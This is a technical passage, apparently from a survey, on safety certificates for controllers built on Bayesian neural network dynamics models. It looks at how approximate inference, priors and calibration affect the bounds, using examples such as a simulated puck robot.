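For the two MuJoCo robots, Wicker and colleagues do not partition variables that do not matter for safety, such as the direction of the car robot's main sensor. This is the only shortcut in this section whose authors applied it to BNN dynamics in a closed loop, though for the car robot they did so over only one step. The bound is sound only if the single interval for each unpartitioned variable covers that variable's full range.

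A variable is safe to leave out of the partition only if it has little influence on the others over a single step. The puck's velocities don't meet this condition. Leaving both out would cut the grid from 30,625 cells to 1,225, but every cell would then include states in which the puck is at rest, and a puck at rest is in the same place one step later. By the argument used above for the slow cells, every bound outside the goal would be zero. Velocity must be partitioned even though the obstacle is defined by position alone, because otherwise the method cannot prove that the puck ever moves.

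### Gaussian mixtures with a known error

Another approach is to replace the BNN with a model that is easier to compute with and track the error this introduces. *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2024) does this one layer at a time. For a known input and Gaussian weights, the output of the first linear layer is exactly Gaussian. The method replaces this Gaussian with a few weighted points. Passing each point through the activation function and the next random layer produces a Gaussian without further error, so the points together give a Gaussian mixture. Merging similar components keeps the mixture small. The proof adds up the Wasserstein errors of the replacements, each multiplied by how much the later layers can stretch it.

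The mixtures' measured errors are very small, but the proved bounds are far larger. On the robot-arm data of Kin8nm, with one hidden layer of 128 units, the measured error is 0.00012 of the output's typical size and the proved bound is 0.042. With two layers, the figures are 0.00018 and 0.46. On a one-dimensional test function, the bound rises from 0.33 for one layer of 64 units to 1.64 for two, so the permitted error is larger than the output itself. More points and components tighten the bound but require more computation.

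A certificate needs the probability of landing in a set $Y$, and a Wasserstein bound has to be converted first. Let $W$ be the bound, in the version that averages squared distances, and let $Y_r$ be the part of $Y$ at least $r$ away from its edge. Then

$$\Pr[\text{BNN output}\in Y]\;\ge\;\Pr[\text{mixture}\in Y_r]-\frac{W^2}{r^2}.$$

To lose no more than 0.01 per step with $W=0.042$, the margin $r$ has to be 0.42 of the output's typical size, which would shrink most targets to nothing. If the measured error could be proved as a bound, a margin of 0.0012 would be enough. The guarantee also holds only at a finite set of inputs, while a cell contains infinitely many. The experiments test BNNs on single regression and classification predictions, not in closed loops.

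The 2025 method of Adams and colleagues for systems with additive noise covers many steps. At each step it approximates the state distribution by a Gaussian mixture and proves a bound on the Wasserstein distance between the two. Whether the bound stays useful depends on the dynamics. In a simplified version, each step adds an approximation error of 0.01, and the dynamics then multiply all distances by at most $L$. The bound stays below 0.09 over any horizon if $L=0.9$, but passes 12 after 50 steps if $L=1.1$. A controller that pulls nearby trajectories together therefore helps certification as well as control. The tests include networks with several hidden layers, but the method treats the dynamics as a single known function, with no posterior over weights.

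### Carrying the weights along

Adams and Venturi (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models*, give up the guarantee and reach much larger systems. They linearise the network in both its input and its weights. If $J_x$ and $J_w$ are the derivatives with respect to state and weights, small deviations evolve as

$$\Delta x_{k+1}=J_x\,\Delta x_k+J_w\,\Delta w,$$

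with the same $\Delta w$ at every step. The covariance between state and weights therefore builds up over time, and their equations track it. This is per-trajectory sampling, carried out with matrices instead of samples.

In Hewing and colleagues' example with an unknown constant offset, where $J_x=0.95$ and $J_w=1$, this calculation gives the correct long-run variance of 400 from the offset. Setting the covariance between state and weights to zero at each step gives 10.3, the per-step answer. For the puck, the full calculation needs only a $558 \times 558$ matrix, which a computer can handle easily.

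The linearisation is exact for their piecewise linear networks as long as no hidden unit changes sign. Over many steps some units do change sign, and a single Gaussian propagated this way became unstable. Adams and Venturi therefore also developed a version that resamples particles. They tested the approach on the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic model with three variables, and on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, whose discretised state is high-dimensional. The predictions were accurate for about as long as the systems are predictable.

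These networks have random weights, drawn from a distribution based on the weights visited during training, so they are close to BNN dynamics models. However, the setting has no controller, and the result is an estimate with no error bound. An engineer could use it to compare controllers or to find the starting states where weight uncertainty matters most, and then run one of the slower methods from those states.

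## How the inference method changes the certificate

Every method so far starts from a precomputed posterior. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be two approximations of $p(w\mid\mathcal{D})$, one from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and one from variational inference. The backward recursion gives a lower bound on $P_{step}$ under each approximation. These bounds can be 0.2 and 0.8 with both proofs correct, and neither is guaranteed to hold under the exact posterior.

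A posterior that is too narrow pushes the estimated probability of safety towards 0 or 1. Suppose, in one dimension, that the puck's predicted position is 1 unit short of a wall and the only uncertainty is a Gaussian error from the posterior. With a standard deviation of 0.8, the puck stays clear of the wall with probability $\Phi(1/0.8)=0.89$. With 0.16, the probability is $\Phi(6.25)$, which is practically 1. If the predicted position is instead 1 unit past the wall, the probabilities are 0.11 and practically 0. Understating the uncertainty therefore inflates the certificate only where the average prediction is safe. A decent controller has safe average predictions nearly everywhere, so in practice understating it mostly makes certificates too high.

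Under per-trajectory sampling, the safety probabilities for two posteriors $q_1$ and $q_2$ differ by at most the total variation distance between them, but this bound is too loose to be of much use. For example, if two Gaussian posteriors over the puck's 554 weights differ only in that every standard deviation is 10 per cent larger in the second, the distance between them is about 0.89. In the example with the wall, the same 10 per cent increase changes the safety probability only from 0.89 to 0.87. So one has to compute the certificate under both posteriors to find out how much it changes.

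### The comparison on the puck

Wicker and colleagues ran their whole procedure on layout V1 with two inference methods.

| Controller | Inference | Simulated success | Average bound | Coverage | Average over covered states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | variational | 0.832 | 0.399 | 0.696 | 0.57 |
| Learned | HMC | 0.789 | 0.212 | 0.639 | 0.33 |
| Synthesised | variational | 1.00 | 0.762 | 0.851 | 0.90 |
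| Synthesised | HMC | 0.94 | 0.789 | 0.808 | 0.98 |

For the learned controllers, the average bound is 1.88 times as high with variational inference as with HMC. Wicker and colleagues say this is because variational inference tends to underestimate uncertainty, and report that its epistemic uncertainty was 5 to 10 times smaller. They plot epistemic uncertainty as a variance, so the standard deviation was probably only 2.2 to 3.2 times smaller. In the example with the wall, a reduction of that size would still raise the probability from 0.89 to at least 0.997.

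For the synthesised controllers, the gap closes and HMC does slightly better. This is consistent with the same explanation, because synthesis steers the puck further from the obstacles. With a margin of 3 instead of 1, standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.16 both give a probability above 0.999. The inference method matters most when the safety margin and the posterior spread are similar in size.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The "variational" posterior is SWAG's, trained for 1,500 epochs (passes through the data) with no prior over the weights, whereas the HMC runs do have a prior. After an initial random sample, each procedure collected data with its own learned controller, so the two posteriors were probably fitted to different transitions. The controllers being certified differ too. The verification also differs if Wicker and colleagues followed their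 own description, which uses weight boxes for a Gaussian posterior and single networks for HMC samples. If the SWAG bounds came from boxes and from the faulty addition that Batten and colleagues found in the earlier code, 0.399 is too high for a reason unrelated to inference.

The table does show that an engineer who swaps the inference method and reruns everything can get nearly twice the average bound. A better controller is unlikely to be the whole reason, since the simulated success rates differ by only 0.043, a gap that chance could produce with 500 simulations each. But each method was run only once, and a second HMC run might have differed considerably from the first.

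A second experiment varies the length of SWAG training from 10 to 1,500 epochs. After 10 epochs, predicted trajectories over ten time steps miss the true ones badly. After 50 they are much better but still drift noticeably, and after 250 and 1,500 they approach the true trajectories. Wicker and colleagues report that the synthesised controllers and their bounds improve along with the fit. However, a posterior that is merely narrower can also give a higher bound, so a higher bound alone does not show that the model predicts better.

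### How approximations distort the posterior

Variational inference with a factorised Gaussian treats all weights as independent. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes the usual training objective, which is to minimise

$$D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\int q(w)\log\frac{q(w)}{p(w\mid\mathcal{D})}\,dw.$$

The integrand is large wherever $q$ puts mass on weights that are improbable under the posterior $p$, so the best $q$ is narrow enough to put little mass on those weights.

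Suppose two hidden units have almost the same output at every state the puck has visited. The data then determine the sum of their output weights but only weakly constrain the difference. Let each weight have posterior variance 1 and let their correlation be $-0.95$. The best factorised Gaussian gives each weight the variance $1-0.95^2=0.0975$. At states the puck has visited, where the sum matters, this approximation overstates the standard deviation by a factor of 1.4. It understates the standard deviation most in places the puck has not explored. In a corner of the plane where only one of the units is active, for example, it gives 0.31 instead of 1. If the true standard deviation of the predicted position there were 0.8, the approximation would give 0.25, and the computed probability of missing the wall would rise from 0.89 to 0.99997.

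Dropout has a different fault. If a fraction $r$ of the hidden units is switched off at random and the rest are scaled up to compensate, a prediction that adds up contributions $c_i$ has the variance

$$\frac{r}{1-r}\sum_i c_i^2.$$

With 50 units that each contribute 0.02 and $r=0.1$, the standard deviation is 0.047. The formula does not include the number of recorded transitions, so collecting ten times as much data leaves the standard deviation at 0.047 if the fitted weights stay the same, although the epistemic uncertainty should fall.

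The width of SWAG's Gaussian matches the scatter of the weights during training, which depends on the optimiser's settings. For one weight near a minimum with curvature $a$, gradient noise of variance $g^2$ and a small learning rate $\varepsilon$, the variance is about $\varepsilon g^2/(2a)$. Halving the learning rate therefore halves the variance, which can raise the certificate without any new data.

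A Laplace approximation is a Gaussian centred on a peak of the posterior, with its width taken from the curvature there, as *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes. It can overstate or understate uncertainty. If a ReLU unit is inactive on all the data, the likelihood has zero curvature in that unit's weights, so the approximation gives them their full prior variance, even though a large enough change would switch the unit on and ruin the fit. The approximation can understate uncertainty because it ignores all other peaks. The common last-layer version also treats the earlier layers as known exactly, as *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025) points out.

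HMC assumes no particular shape for the posterior, but a short run may stay close to its starting point. For the puck on V1, Wicker and colleagues discarded 25 samples and kept the next 500, and on V2 they discarded only 5. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) used 50,000 tuning steps per chain for networks with about 700 weights, followed by 10,000 steps from which 1,000 samples were kept. The puck's HMC posterior is therefore a rough approximation itself, which makes it a doubtful standard for judging the other method.

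A chain can miss many of the posterior's peaks without affecting the certificate. Reordering the 50 hidden units gives about $3\times10^{64}$ weight vectors that all compute the same function, so sampling one of them is enough. Missing a peak matters when its weights predict different motion. If half the posterior mass has the puck stopping short of the obstacle and half has it sliding into it, the safety probability is 0.5, but a chain stuck at one peak gives an estimate of 1 or 0.

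Evidence on how often chains get stuck is mixed. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) found that separate chains for one image classifier, from the 2021 study by Izmailov and colleagues, differed in accuracy by up to 8 per cent on some kinds of corrupted image. But in *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), three ways of combining ten HMC runs from different starting points gave very similar predictions, and the paper concludes that combining runs did not help to explore more modes. Kobialka and colleagues found that samplers stay confined to separate modes in small networks and move more freely in larger ones, and that predictions mostly stop improving after 10 to 20 chains.

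### Prior, noise and temperature

Even a perfect sampler leaves choices that change the certificate. Near a good fit, Kobialka and colleagues approximate the posterior covariance of the weights by

$$\left(\frac{J^\top J}{\sigma^2}+\frac{I}{\tau^2}\right)^{-1},$$

where $J$ holds the derivatives of the predictions on the training data with respect to the weights, $\sigma$ is the noise level in the likelihood and $\tau$ is the prior standard deviation. Take a direction in weight space in which the squared derivatives add up to 100, with $\sigma=0.1$ and $\tau=1$. The posterior standard deviation is 0.01, and doubling $\sigma$ doubles it, while doubling $\tau$ has almost no effect. In a direction that the data do not constrain at all, the standard deviation is simply $\tau$.

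The prior therefore sets the spread of the predictions where the puck has never been. *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (Arnstad, Storvik and colleagues, 2026) shows this on a one-dimensional regression with 60 points and a network of 100 hidden units. Three samplers targeting the posterior under the same Gaussian prior gave average predictions that looked identical within the range of the data. Under that prior, the predictions wobbled where the curve was flat and spread out quickly beyond the data. With a prior that lets weights be exactly zero, they followed the flat parts closely. In this example the choice of prior mattered far more than the choice of sampler. The sparse prior did well because the true curve was flat. If the table had a sticky patch just outside the explored area, the same bias toward flatness could produce a confident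 but false certificate.

Redundant weights also make the exact posterior harder to certify with weight boxes. Along directions that leave every prediction unchanged, this posterior is as wide as the prior. A box must be just as wide to contain much of the posterior mass, and because its sides are parallel to the axes, it also includes weights that change the predictions. An approximate posterior that is too narrow along these directions is easier to certify with boxes, even if its predictive distribution is the same.

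The noise level also affects the bound through the margin $\epsilon$ that the recursion adds around each predicted state. For the noise-free puck, $\sigma$ is a modelling decision. Wicker and colleagues give their likelihood as a mean squared error and don't specify its scale. Averaging the squared errors over up to 7,500 transitions, instead of summing them, would give the whole data set the weight of one observation and make the posterior up to 87 times wider in the directions that the data determine.

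Rescaling of this kind is known as tempering. A tempered posterior has the form

$$p_T(w\mid\mathcal{D})\propto\big(p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T}.$$

For a Gaussian posterior, the temperature $T$ multiplies the variance. In the example with the wall, $T=0.1$ raises the probability of safety from 0.89 to 0.99996, and $T=4$ lowers it to 0.73. Several earlier studies had found that temperatures below 1 improve predictions. Izmailov and colleagues saw little need for them with HMC and attributed most of the effect to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images. They also found that the scale of the prior had fairly little effect on accuracy. That is reassuring for classification, but average accuracy depends mostly on inputs similar to the training data, while a certificate also covers states far from that data.

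### Recent comparisons on regression and dynamics

Kobialka and colleagues compare four methods on regression tasks, with networks about the size of the puck's. On a data set about the energy use of buildings, the results over three train-test splits were:

| Method | Root mean squared error | Average log predictive density |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.065 | −1.046 |
| Factorised variational inference | 0.126 | −0.945 |
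| Ensemble of ten | 0.050 | 1.561 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 0.041 | 1.947 |

Sampling is clearly best, but the low scores of the first two methods do not come from overconfidence. Both methods score close to $-1$ on this data set and the other three, which is about what a Gaussian prediction with a standard deviation of about 1 would score here. Their error bars were probably about ten times wider than their errors, most likely because of the noise term added to the predictions. A certificate based on these predictions would be far too low. The usual warning that approximations that take little compute are overconfident applies to the weights, and a badly chosen noise level can still make the predictions underconfident.

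Rankings also change with the problem. In *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, ensembles had the smallest epistemic spread of the neural network methods, followed by variational inference and then dropout. Dropout was still closer to the reference than variational inference was.

*Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe, 2026) is the closest study to this setting. It uses dynamics models with ordinary hidden layers and a Gaussian posterior over the last layer, keeps the architecture and posterior family fixed, and changes only the training loss. On a simulated system that moves slowly along most of its path and fast elsewhere, about 82 per cent of the samples come from the slow parts. Training on the one-step likelihood raises the learned noise above its true value of 0.01 to account for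 the large errors in the fast parts. Training with a loss that grows linearly rather than quadratically for large errors recovers nearly the right noise.

On recordings from a balancing unicycle robot, the training loss that gave the best one-step predictions had a median squared error of 0.005 for one step and a median error of 0.200 after 100 steps. A loss computed on the model's own simulated trajectories doubled the one-step error to 0.010 but cut the error after 100 steps to 0.021. Choosing between these posteriors by one-step error would therefore select the one that predicts worse over the horizon of a certificate.

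Brunzema and colleagues acknowledge that a posterior trained this way no longer approximates the Bayesian one. The recursion still gives a sound bound, because its proof works for any distribution over weights, but that bound is no longer a degree of belief derived from Bayes' rule. They found that on several simulated systems, predictions from models trained with their trajectory-based loss tend to cover the true trajectories less often than those from an older multi-step method. Giving more weight to the term that keeps the posterior near the prior, which works much like tempering, can improve coverage. They did not test any of these models in a closed loop.

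### A sensitivity check

The comparison on the puck could be repeated so that it does isolate the posterior:

1. Fix one data set, one controller, one partition and one horizon.
2. Fit several posteriors to the same data: HMC from several starting points, variational inference, a Laplace approximation and SWAG. Refit some of them with the prior scale halved and doubled, and with other noise levels.
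3. Draw the same number of networks from each posterior and verify them one at a time, so that no method gains or loses from weight boxes.
4. Report the lowest and highest bound for each cell, along with the averages and the coverage.

Comparing HMC with SWAG requires repeated HMC runs as a baseline. If two HMC runs differ by 0.1 in some cell, a difference of 0.1 between HMC and SWAG in that cell is not evidence that the inference method matters there. The spread between runs should be reported per cell because an average can hide differences. In the table for the puck, the synthesised controllers have nearly equal averages, but SWAG covers more states with weaker bounds.

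For the puck, each posterior takes about 6 hours to certify on the 90-core machine, so ten would take two and a half days. Simulating trajectories under each posterior first would take little computation and would show which are worth certifying.

If the bounds for a cell range from 0.75 to 0.80, the choice of inference method matters little there, though all the posteriors may still share an error about the plant. If they range from 0.2 to 0.8, the engineer should report 0.2 and collect more data where the posteriors disagree. The lowest bound holds for each posterior on the list, but under per-step sampling it may not hold for a mixture of them, because a mixture can alternate between two models that are each safe alone, like members A and B of the earlier ensemble.

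## Whether the model's uncertainty is calibrated well enough to trust

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies engineers observe on the plant. Ten posteriors can give nearly the same certificate and all be wrong about the puck, because they share the same data, architecture and usually noise distribution. Engineers can detect such an error only by comparing the model's predictions with the plant's behavior.

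### Calibration of steps, trajectories and certificates

For a single step, let $F_{x,u}$ be the model's distribution function for one state variable after action $u$ in state $x$. By the definition that Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) use in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the model is calibrated if

$$\Pr\left[x_{k+1}\le F^{-1}_{x_k,u_k}(p)\right]=p\quad\text{for all } p\in[0,1].$$

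If the model is calibrated, its 95 per cent prediction intervals contain the next value in 95 per cent of transitions. This is an average over all states, so coverage can be much lower in some of them. For example, if one transition in ten is near an obstacle, and the intervals cover 59 per cent of those transitions and 99 per cent of the rest, the overall coverage is still 95 per cent.

One-step calibration is not enough for a certificate. Suppose a puck stays on the left side of a table in half of all runs and on the right side in the rest. A model that ignores the state and gives each side a probability of 0.5 at every step is calibrated for one step. If the puck starts on the left and the goal is the whole right side, this model gives a probability of 0.999 of reaching the goal within ten steps, although the puck never does. Malik and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states,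 a calibrated model gives the correct value for a controller, but that value is an average over the states the controller visits in the long run. In this example, the model's errors for the two sides cancel in that average.

A model is calibrated over whole trajectories if a set of trajectories to which it assigns probability 0.95 contains 95 per cent of real runs. This is stricter than coverage at each step separately, because a run that leaves the predicted range at even one step is outside the set.

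For certificates, the requirement is one-sided because the certified value is a lower bound. Writing $K_0(x_0)$ for the bound at the starting state, it is

$$\Pr\left[\text{the real run succeeds}\mid K_0(x_0)\ge p\right]\ge p\quad\text{for all } p.$$

Among starting states certified at 0.9 or more, at least 90 per cent of real runs should succeed. This success rate is also an average, so it can reach 90 per cent even when some of the bounds are false. For example, if the puck succeeds every time from half of these states and 80 per cent of the time from the other half, the average is 90 per cent, but a bound of 0.9 is false for the second half.

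### Calibrated on average, but over which plants?

Bayesian probabilities are calibrated automatically under one condition. Imagine drawing weights from the prior, building a plant with exactly those dynamics, recording data $\mathcal{D}$ from it, computing the exact posterior and running the controller once. Now repeat this with many plants. Among the repetitions in which $P_{traj}$ comes out as $p$, a fraction $p$ of the runs succeed, because $P_{traj}$ is the probability of success given the data:

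$$\Pr[\text{success}\mid P_{traj}=p]=\mathbb{E}\big[\Pr[\text{success}\mid\mathcal{D}]\,\big|\,P_{traj}=p\big]=p.$$

Any sound lower bound on $P_{traj}$ then meets the one-sided requirement for certificates, however few data there are. ($P_{step}$ has no such property when the dynamics stay fixed.)

The frequency in this argument is taken across many plants, but an engineer usually has only one. In the table example, suppose the unknown tilt $\theta$ has a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the engineer measures it once with noise of variance 1. Over many tables drawn from this prior, the 95 per cent posterior interval contains the tilt 95 per cent of the time. For a level table, intervals that are each computed from a single new measurement would contain the true tilt 99.4 per cent of the time. For a table with a tilt of 3, they would contain it only 41 per cent of the time, because the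 prior pulls every estimate towards zero. If each interval used 100 measurements, this would rise to 94 per cent, so data can make up for a prior that fits the plant poorly, provided the model can describe the plant.

For a BNN, it is hard to say what the population of plants would be. The usual prior gives each weight an independent Gaussian distribution, mostly for convenience. A draw from this prior is a random nonlinear function, whereas the puck obeys linear equations. The theorem that guarantees calibration on average is true, but the average is over random nonlinear pucks that nobody will encounter in practice.

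### Four premises

A certificate is informative about a particular plant only if all of the following hold:

1. The bound is sound for the posterior that the engineer computed.
2. That posterior is close to the exact one.
3. The prior, the architecture and the noise law admit the plant.
4. The data are informative about the states that the closed loop visits.

A proof establishes the first premise if the code implements it correctly, but Batten and colleagues found released code that contained an incorrect implementation. The second premise is doubtful for the puck, because changing the inference method nearly doubled the average bound. The third and fourth premises can be false even if the proof is correct and the posterior is exact.

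The third fails if, for example, a loose cable on the table catches the puck in 1 per cent of steps, changing one velocity component by 0.5. Whether it catches depends on the cable's position, which is not among the four state variables. All other prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.01. A Gaussian noise term fitted to these errors has a standard deviation of about 0.05, so its 95 per cent intervals cover 99 per cent of transitions and look cautious. But a catch is nearly ten standard deviations out, and the model gives it a probability of about $10^{-22}$ instead of 0.01. If every catch sends the puck into the obstacle, the chance of a safe 50-step run is about 0.61, while the certificate may be close to 1. More data would not fix this, because the noise is not Gaussian. The engineer would need a different noise model, such as the random network input of Depeweg and colleagues.

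An experiment by Malik and colleagues comes close to isolating this premise. Their agent repeatedly picks one of several options, using Bayesian linear regression to predict the rewards. This model has an exact posterior, so approximate inference cannot cause any miscalibration. Correcting the predicted probabilities changed the total reward by less than 0.2 per cent on two synthetic data sets built to satisfy the linear assumption. It raised the reward on each of four real data sets, in one case from 208 to 604, though one of the increases is about the size of the statistical error. Malik and colleagues attribute the difference to the linear model being wrong for the real data.

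The fourth premise fails when networks extrapolate confidently. Suppose the recordings contain speeds up to 0.5, at which the puck keeps 93 per cent of its velocity per step, and the data determine this factor to within a standard deviation of 0.001. Above a speed of 1, the puck rides on a film of air and keeps 98 per cent. Networks that extend the linear relationship from the data predict that a speed of 2 will fall to 1.86, with a standard deviation of 0.002. The true value is 1.96, so the error is 50 standard deviations. An exact posterior would be less certain if its prior allowed the relationship to change beyond the data, but five separately trained networks may all extend the same line.

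Using the model to choose the controller makes this worse, because the search tends to find such errors, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the model's blind spots. A common defence is to keep to regions where the networks' predictions agree. For example, *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates only where its ensemble's uncertainty is low enough, and assumes the model is accurate enough there. That assumption fails on the film of air, where the networks agree on a wrong prediction.

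In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested how a model's uncertainty changes when it simulates forward from an unfamiliar state. They trained image-based world models, similar to that of Seo and colleagues, on four simulated tasks with five runs each, and measured uncertainty as the disagreement among an ensemble of five predictors. From each run they took the ten starting states with the least disagreement and the ten with the most, and used the model to simulate 50 steps from each. After the unfamiliar starts, disagreement soon fell to the level seen after familiar starts, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The simulated states had drifted back to familiar regions, whether or not the body would have gone there in the environment. The models also predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the environment.

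The evidence is more favorable for models that use physical state variables, as the puck's does. In a qualitative comparison, an ensemble of this kind gave unstable predictions after an unfamiliar start, but its members continued to disagree strongly. The test is lenient, however, because Berger and colleagues selected unfamiliar starts by their high disagreement, which excluded all the states in which the ensemble is confidently wrong from the first step.

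Wicker and colleagues did not measure coverage for their BNNs. Their 2021 paper calls the puck's model well calibrated because its uncertainty is higher where there are fewer data, but this shows only that the model ranks states sensibly by uncertainty. They write that the uncertainty for the two MuJoCo robots has no interpretable pattern and may not be very well calibrated, and they express a similar doubt about the hovercraft. They still obtained good lower bounds for part of the ball robot's state space and high ones for a single step of the car robot.

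### Small errors over many steps

Slight overconfidence at each step can become serious over a trajectory. If a model's 95 per cent intervals contain the true value 95 per cent of the time and errors are independent across steps, the intervals at 20 consecutive steps all contain the true value with probability $0.95^{20}\approx0.36$. If the intervals contain it only 90 per cent of the time, that probability falls to $0.90^{20}\approx0.12$. Real errors are usually correlated, which raises both probabilities. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the intervals either all contain the true value or all miss it, and the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.90.

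A safety certificate is especially sensitive to the tails of the model's predictive distribution. If errors are Gaussian and the model's 95 per cent intervals contain only 90 per cent of outcomes, the true standard deviation is 1.19 times the stated one. If a wall is four stated standard deviations away at every step, the stated risk of hitting it within 50 independent steps is 0.16 per cent, but the true risk is 2.0 per cent, about twelve times as high.

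Real ensembles can be off by much more. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested a published world model of a four-legged robot on 20 separate 400-step trajectories from ten recorded episodes. A band of one standard deviation either side of the prediction should contain the true value 68 per cent of the time. With the ensemble's disagreement as the standard deviation, the band contained it 16 per cent of the time after one step and 4.6 per cent of the time over the first 100 steps.

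Part of the shortfall comes from how the released software combines predictions. At every step, it averages the five members' predictions and feeds the average back to all of them, so their trajectories cannot diverge as the error grows. When Singh let each member continue from its own prediction, coverage over 100 steps rose to 33 per cent. The members also share 89 per cent of their parameters. Singh trained ensembles of three fully separate networks, which reached 48 per cent on held-out episodes when each network continued from its own prediction.

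The same model also learns a noise level, and this was far too small because of a flaw in the training loss. Training compares the recorded value $y$ with a random sample from the predicted Gaussian. The expected squared error of that sample is

$$(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2,$$

which is smallest at $\sigma=0$ however noisy the plant is. On artificial data with known noise, this loss gave noise levels 22 times too low, while the Gaussian likelihood recovered 98 per cent of the true level. In the backward recursion, a collapsed $\sigma$ would shrink the margin around every predicted state to almost nothing.

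Disagreement still ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps. That may be enough for planning, and Malik and colleagues note that uncalibrated forecasts can work if they rank the actions correctly. A certificate also needs the size of the error. The results cover only one robot and one gait under recorded actions. Nobody outside the original project knows whether the released model was trained on the ten episodes.

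*HopCast* (Shahid and Fleming, 2025) compared ways of carrying uncertainty forward on five simulated systems without controllers, at three noise levels. It summed the squared differences between stated and observed coverage over nine prediction intervals, from 10 to 90 per cent. The third column converts this sum into a typical gap per interval.

| Method | Calibration error | Typical gap, percentage points | Average interval width |
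|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, only the mean carried forward | 0.21 | 15 | 7.56 |
| Ensemble, moment matching | 0.68 | 27 | 3.63 |
| Ensemble, trajectory sampling | 0.075 | 9 | 11.48 |
| HopCast | 0.046 | 7 | 9.03 |

Moment matching did worst, with intervals that were far too narrow. Trajectory sampling was much better, and it was not always overconfident. At the lowest noise level on two of the systems, its intervals were probably too wide, because they were wider than those of a nearly calibrated method with similar prediction errors. Intervals that are too wide would make a certificate lower than necessary, but not false. The ensemble results also look somewhat better than they should, because Shahid and Fleming chose the number of members to improve calibration.

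### Recalibration on held-out data

The simplest repair is to measure the miscalibration and correct for it. Malik and colleagues set aside $M$ transitions, compute the predicted distribution function $F_i$ for each, and record how often the observed value $\bar{x}_i$ falls below each predicted quantile:

$$R(p)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[F_i(\bar{x}_i)\le p\right].$$

$R(p)$ is the fraction of observed values that fall below the model's predicted $p$ quantile. If only 90 per cent of the values fall below the predicted 95 per cent quantile, $R(0.95)$ is 0.90. The correction replaces the model's predicted distribution function $F_{x,u}$ with $R(F_{x,u})$, usually with a smooth curve fitted to $R$. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, an agent with this correction needed about half as many samples as the method of Chua and colleagues.

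With enough data, the corrected model is calibrated for single steps on average over the held-out distribution, but it may not be calibrated near the obstacle or over 50 steps. The correction also doesn't update an existing certificate. An engineer would have to widen the noise or the posterior to match the correction and run the certification again.

Singh rescaled the robot model's uncertainty separately for each horizon. The required factor was 6.6 for one step and 42 over 368 steps, so no single factor would have worked. Factors fitted on nine episodes and tested on the tenth restored the coverage of the one-standard-deviation band. Over 100 steps, the two-standard-deviation band still covered only 84 per cent, rather than the 95 per cent expected under a Gaussian, because large errors were too common. The evidence from models that had not trained on the test episodes was mixed. A backward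 recursion uses only one-step predictions, so it also cannot use a factor fitted for step 100.

HopCast corrects whole trajectories differently, by storing the errors of a simple predictor and looking up those from similar situations. Similarity depends on the starting state, the current state and the time step. HopCast has no coverage guarantee and works only on trajectories that are no longer than those in its training data and use the same time step.

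### Conformal prediction for whole runs

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee even if the dynamics model is wrong. For trajectories, one version runs the final controller $n$ times on the plant and gives each run a score, its largest deviation from the predicted trajectory $\hat{x}_k$ relative to a predicted spread $r_k$:

$$s=\max_{k\le N}\frac{\|x_k-\hat{x}_k\|}{r_k}.$$

Let $q$ be the $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest score. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the next run stays within $q\,r_k$ of its prediction at all steps. A 95 per cent guarantee needs at least 19 runs, and with exactly 19, $q$ is the largest score. Taking the maximum over the steps requires far less data than combining separate guarantees for 50 steps with a Bonferroni correction, which would need 99.9 per cent for each step and therefore at least 999 runs. A poor model widens the tube but does not invalidate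 it, so the second, third and fourth premises are no longer necessary.

The guarantee averages over both the calibration runs and the starting states. With 19 calibration runs, there is a chance of about 13 per cent that the resulting tube covers less than 90 per cent of future runs. If the tube avoids the obstacle and ends in the goal for only half of the starting states, all the failures may fall in that half, so up to 10 per cent of the runs from these approved states may fail.

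The method requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration runs and the new run would be equally probable in any order. Successive steps of one run are not exchangeable, so the units have to be whole episodes, as Singh points out.

Changing the controller breaks exchangeability, because the new controller takes the plant through different states, where the model may have different errors. For the noise-free puck, two controllers that act identically throughout a run produce the same trajectory from the same start. Coverage therefore falls by at most the share of starts from which their actions ever differ. Synthesis changes the actions nearly everywhere, so this share is close to 1. Runs recorded under the learned controller therefore give almost no guarantee for the synthesised one, and the engineer needs to record new runs.

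### Conformance of uncertainty sets

Instead of correcting probabilities, one can add disturbances to a model until it can reproduce the measured runs. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) do this in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*. They start from a given model and attach sets of possible disturbances with $d$ adjustable sizes. A linear programme then finds the smallest sizes that account for all $n$ measured runs. If the next run comes from the same distribution, the model also accounts for it with an average probability of at least

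$$1-\frac{d}{n+1}.$$

For the puck, an engineer could take a smooth network as the given model and attach one disturbance to each of the four state variables. With 300 new runs, the average coverage would be at least 0.987, and with 99.98 per cent confidence the coverage would be at least 0.95. The 300 trajectories that trained the BNN cannot serve as these runs, because they come from a series of earlier controllers and the network has already adapted to them.

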